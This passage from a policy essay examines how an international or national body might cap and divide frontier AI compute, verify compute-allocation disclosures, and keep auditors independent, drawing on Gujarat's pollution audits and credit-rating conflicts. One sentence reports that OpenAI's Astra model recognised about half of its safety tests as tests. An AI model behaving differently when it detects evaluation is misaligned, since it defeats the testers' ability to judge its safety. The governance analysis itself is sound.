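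Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, roughly a month's work for a million H100s. The draft treaty doesn't list this approval among the major decisions. Read literally, it would therefore let the United States approve such runs for its own developers and refuse them to a Japanese or British developer. The author defends the 52 per cent as probably the least the United States would accept, but admits that it underrepresents most of the world's people. Other countries could at least see what they would be agreeing to under this rule, which they couldn't with "bargaining clout".

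Forethought's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States held 61 per cent of its votes in 1964 under a temporary agreement, and a permanent one limited any member to 40 per cent from 1973. The draft AGI treaty would also be temporary, ending by 2045, or within five years of AGI's arrival if that is sooner. The comparison may be too hopeful. Other countries caught up in satellites, but a country that led an AGI project might need its partners less by the time they renegotiated.

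Oil exporters have experience of dividing a total among countries. OPEC makes its main decisions unanimously, so any member can hold out for a larger quota. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates delayed an agreement between OPEC and its allies for about two weeks, until the group raised the baseline for the UAE's quota from roughly 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. Angola left OPEC in December 2023 after getting a smaller quota than it wanted. An international compute body would face the same risks, and its quotas would no longer cover the data centres of a country that left.

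### Setting the cap and dividing it separately

The experience of the American fishery councils suggests that whichever candidate divides the cap, a different body should set it. Under the United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008, an expert committee recommends a limit on national emissions for each five-year period, and Parliament votes on it. The committee has no say in which companies get carbon permits.

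Australia plans a similar separation for AI safety. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announced duties cover security, independent evaluation and incident reports, but not compute. The government hasn't yet decided which companies they would apply to.

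The separation would fail if the dividing body could change how it counts chips. If the legislature set a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents and the dividing body lowered every chip's rating by 10 per cent, developers could run hardware that used to count as 333,000 under the same cap. A narrower definition of capabilities research would have a similar effect. Whoever sets the cap, or a third body that measures use, should therefore decide both the chip ratings and the definition.

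Changes to the cap can also favour one developer. Under the Talmud rule, for example, the first cuts would fall on the larger developers, so A would have a strong reason to lobby the people who set the cap, while D would have little to gain from resisting a cut.

Having one body set the cap and another divide it can slow changes, because a change may need two decisions instead of one. The body that sets the cap would also know less about how developers use their chips, so the two would have to share data. The law could let the body that sets the cap immediately cut every quota by the same percentage if researchers suddenly found a way to get much more from each chip. The dividing body could then review the shares at its usual speed.

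### What other safeguards cost

A fixed formula makes favours harder to grant, but it stays in force after the industry changes. Automatically updating its data every six months would reduce this problem, although the formula still couldn't handle an unforeseen event, such as a merger or a new kind of chip. An emergency power to depart from the formula would help, provided that each use expired within a few months unless the legislature extended it.

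If the body publishes its reasons, a developer that loses out can compare its treatment with its rivals'. American agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft rule, and most rules take effect at least 30 days after publication. Sixty days for comments and 30 days' notice would take up a full quarter, so a body that revised its rules every three months would always be working on the next revision. It could instead consult fully only on changes to the formula and publish a short explanation for each quota. Even a short explanation might reveal when a developer plans its next large run, so the body would have to withhold some details, and rivals would then suspect it of hiding a favour.

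Appeals correct mistakes, but they can also let developers gain from delay. Suppose a revision cuts A's quota from 120,000 H100-equivalents to about 109,100, and A keeps the old quota while it appeals. A six-month appeal gives A about 6.7 × 10^25 extra operations even if it loses, roughly three times the outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. If the cut takes effect immediately and A wins, it cannot recover the lost time. The body could reserve 3 per cent of the cap, or 9,000 H100-equivalents, to compensate successful appellants, but everyone's quota would be slightly smaller. A 30-day limit for routine appeals would reduce the harm in both cases, but judges would have less time to examine technical evidence.

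If quotas expire, someone has to justify renewing them. The free permits in the European carbon market show how long a temporary privilege can last when its holders fight to extend it. Quotas that expired every two years would make developers less certain about long projects, and each renewal would bring more lobbying. The cap shouldn't expire with the quotas, because a deadlock over renewal would then release all the restricted compute at once.

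The law would also have to say what happens if the body can't agree on new quotas in time. If equal awards applied by default, C and D would gain from blocking an agreement on proportional quotas. If the old quotas continued, developers whose fleets had grown slowly would gain from blocking a revision. A default that cut every expired quota by 5 per cent a month would give them all a reason to agree, though the developers with the most money could hold out longest.

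## Who counts the compute, and who pays the auditor

These safeguards work only if somebody knows how much compute each developer has used. If A may use 60,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research but inspectors can't tell 60,000 from 84,000, A can use 84,000 without being caught. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties of AI development that inspectors can verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify because chips are physical objects that draw power. To verify the allocation, inspectors also have to find out what the chips were used for.

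### From machine logs to a published figure

The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company divides its compute, checked by an outside auditor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of pacing AI needs such reports, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a law made companies wait before using a new model in their own research, a company could break it by running the model on chips that inspectors didn't know about. The auditor therefore has to check that the company used its known chips as it claims and that there are no others.

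Larsen and Dean set out four steps. First, the company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also records the person responsible, where the code and data are, the AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For a customer's query, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation will be used in training. It also includes the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it.

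Linking agents to jobs would help show how much of the research AI is doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

In the second step, the company converts its chip-hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories and estimates how many chips were idle. If it has only one type of chip, the conversion rate doesn't affect the percentages. But a company might run 10,000 new chips on research and 100,000 H100s on everything else. Research then takes 18 per cent of its compute if each new chip counts as 2.2 H100s, which breaks a 15 per cent cap, but 14.5 per cent if each counts as 1.7, which is within the cap.

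AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs together. The table shows Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company, and the same company after moving compute out of research. The second column illustrates a milder limit than the 15 per cent they propose.

| Use of compute | Unrestricted | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' queries that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
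| Other queries from customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The idle chips need checking too. For A, which has 400,000 H100-equivalents, the idle 7 per cent is 28,000, nearly half its research quota under a 15 per cent cap. An idle chip draws only a small fraction of its full power, so electricity records would help to expose a company that was secretly using its idle chips.

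In the third step, perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the percentages along with its method, conversion rates, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in those projects was really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If only a fiftieth was, the chance would be 45 per cent, although a year of samples would almost certainly include some. Readers would still have to recognise the capabilities research from the company's own description.

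The last step is the outside audit. Larsen and Dean expect the reports to make companies check themselves as well, because a chief executive would want to be sure the reports were accurate. They also warn that employees might run a scheme without their leaders' knowledge.

### Mixed research and chips outside the company

Larsen and Dean admit that they can't precisely define capabilities research, which in their scheme includes work that also improves safety. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for large gains in capability. This is reasonable for the length of the delay, but less reassuring for the division of compute, because a small change in the definition can favour one developer over another.

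Even running a finished model can be research. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes running models for customers from running them as part of a lab's internal training programme. A lab could have a model work on hard problems for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answers faster. The chips do much the same work whether the output goes to customers or into training, so an auditor would need to know where it went.

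Contracts that forbid the company to keep conversations make this harder. A friendly firm could buy access to A's model under such a contract, use it to improve A's training methods and pass the results back, and A's log would show only a paying customer. A could also use B's model for research, and B would honestly report that compute as serving a customer.

Larsen and Dean are especially worried that companies will use outside compute or misclassify research, because a company can do either without telling an outright lie. They would make each company state explicitly that it has done neither. A false statement would be easier to punish, but an auditor would still need access to suppliers and partners to discover it.

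Outsiders can roughly check the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes estimates for five developers, based on their disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and studies of large data centres. The estimates are uncertain enough to need ranges, so they could expose a missing data centre more easily than a few thousand missing chips.

Google and Meta are harder to measure because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, and says it isn't clear that their frontier labs use even half of that. Suppose a lab uses 40 per cent of its parent company's chips, and the law caps capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute. If the cap is calculated from the parent's whole fleet, the lab can use 37.5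 per cent of its own compute for capabilities research.

### How much a 6 per cent error matters

Larsen and Dean think that their basic method would fail if companies tried hard to beat it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then. In their summary of the estimate, they don't specify what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. If it applies to A's research quota of 60,000 H100-equivalents, the error is 3,600. If it applies to all of A's compute, the error is 24,000, or 40 per cent of the quota. That is more than D's whole quota, which would be 15,000 under the same cap.

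The disclosure gives each use as a share of all compute, so a cautious regulator would plan for the larger figure. If every company exceeded its limit by that much, research would take 21 per cent of compute instead of 15. With fleets doubling every five to seven months, this would shorten a delay of about a year by roughly two and a half to three and a half months.

Honest mistakes would do less damage than cheating. Independent errors of 6 per cent in 26 fortnightly reports would mostly cancel out, leaving an average error of a little over 1 per cent for the year. A company that cheats would misreport in the same direction every time, so its errors would not cancel out.

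The regulator could allow for this by lowering the cap to 9 per cent, so that even a company that cheated successfully would stay within 15 per cent. A would then get 36,000 H100-equivalents if it was honest and up to 60,000 if it cheated. Cheating would give it two-thirds more research compute, compared with two-fifths under the original cap, and an honest company would get less compute because its rivals might cheat.

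Penalties have to outweigh these gains. At the earlier auction price of $11,000 a permit, an extra 24,000 H100-equivalents would be worth $264 million a year. If an auditor had a one in five chance of catching A, the penalty would have to exceed $1.3 billion to remove the expected profit. Larsen and Dean would begin with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. That law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a separate fine for each of 26 false reports would cost A only $26 million.

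*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Larsen and Dean want to move the disclosures to financial reports, or to a regulation with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. An American executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. A private developer doesn't file the same public accounts, but Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026), so it now also has investors to answer to.

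### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Strong penalties don't help if the auditor has a reason to overlook the offence. Some of the best evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost. This happened even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

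Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the 24,000 that other plants reported paying on average.
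- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other plants, to see how the old system worked. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particles in boiler smoke exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

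The new arrangement cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts were at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

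Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. For instance, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor without repeat readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract business without random assignment. The package didn't end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

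A compute regulator could copy the central fund and the repeat checks fairly easily. All developers would pay a levy, and a second team of auditors would recheck a random sample of logs without telling the first team which ones. Assigning auditors to developers at random would achieve less, because only a few organisations could audit a frontier developer, and each would expect to audit the same clients again. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year.

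Rechecking a classification is also harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two careful researchers may disagree about whether an experiment advances capabilities. The regulator could at least publish how often the two teams disagree. Results clustered just below the limit, which were suspicious in Gujarat, wouldn't reliably indicate fraud here, because an honest developer would also want to use nearly all of its quota and might report 14.9 per cent every fortnight.

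### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds usually chooses the agency that rates them and pays its fee, so an agency known for harsh ratings may lose business. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Some honest analysts would also have failed to foresee the collapse in house prices, so that figure doesn't show how much the fees mattered.

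Comparisons between raters are better evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In another study, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

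Reforms have mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an issuer couldn't withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only ordered a study. Company audits changed more in 2002, when Congress created a body to oversee auditors. But Congress didn't require companies to change audit firms regularly, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea. A compute law should therefore take the choice of auditor away from developers before an audit industry grows up around them.

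If investors rather than issuers paid for bond ratings, the rater would have less reason to please the issuer, but investors who already owned a bond might still prefer a good rating. A developer's rivals most want an accurate audit of its compute, but they would also have reasons to want a harsh one. Funding audits through a common levy on developers avoids giving any one of them a client's power over the auditor.

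### Who picks the evaluators, and what they may publish

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Amodei proposes audits by government agencies or licensed independent organisations. Licensing would exclude some poor auditors, but Gujarat also licensed its auditors.

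METR, which Anthropic had invited to evaluate it, concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic had given METR interviews with researchers, test scores for unreleased models and other internal data. The finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, which is some evidence of METR's independence. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which may have made the finding less awkward.

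Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions. He also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He gave two plausible reasons for them, commercial secrecy and the danger of showing rivals how to go faster. But a developer under a cap would have the same reasons for hiding a breach. The administering body should receive the full report and decide what to withhold from the public.

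Company statements are a poor substitute for this access. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tested 61 public claims by 12 model creators against the information released with them, and could directly verify only 21 per cent. An outsider couldn't tell whether the rest were true.

Evaluators can depend on developers even without taking their money. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier warned that only people with access to chips and AI models can do the research needed to hold the labs accountable. A developer that supplies this access can reduce it after a critical report. The levy should therefore cover the auditors' compute as well as their salaries.

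The supply of trusted evaluators is also small. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* raises "METR's monopoly on trust" and the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. Such a scheme could widen the pool if researchers served for a few months under permanent staff. Many researchers would own shares in a developer or want a job at one, so selection would have to exclude those with the closest ties.

A critical finding may have no effect if the company can ignore it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The model had recognised about half of the tests as tests. Under a cap, the law could specify in advance that any compute auditors can't verify counts as capabilities research. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep clear logs.

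The evaluators also need protection, even if they work for a public body. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and the courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds. A compute auditor could have a fixed term, a right to send findings directly to the administering body, and a record of any changes superiors made to them. Audit firms should also be barred from selling other services to the developers, since A could reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract.

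### Letting rivals do the checking

The body could have engineers from developer B audit its rival, developer A, instead of paying outsiders to do it. B's engineers know how long a large training run should take and how a company might disguise one. B also has a reason to find cheating, because it would lose customers if A used hidden research to build a better model. Unlike a hired auditor, B wouldn't need A's goodwill to stay in business.

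To decide whether a job was capabilities research, B's engineer might have to read A's code, and couldn't forget any useful ideas in it afterwards. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets and antitrust among the legal risks of pacing arrangements. B could also delay A's next model by objecting to legitimate experiments. Or A and B could agree to overlook each other's breaches while C and D obeyed the cap.

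Rival governments have inspected each other under stricter conditions. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans used an X-ray scanner to tell a banned missile from a similar, permitted one without taking it apart. Inspectors could likewise count A's chips or read its power meters without seeing its code. But those methods verify only how much compute A has, and the harder disputes would be about what A was using it for.

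A safer option is to let rivals suggest where to look and have independent auditors inspect. B could submit evidence that A was hiding research in a particular data centre, and the auditors would report only whether they had found a breach. A small deposit, which B would lose if the claim was frivolous, could discourage harassment.

Rivals might not use this power much, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another member at short notice, yet no country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation can bring retaliation, and a developer with something to hide would be reluctant to start a round of inspections. The auditors would therefore have to make random checks even when nobody complained.
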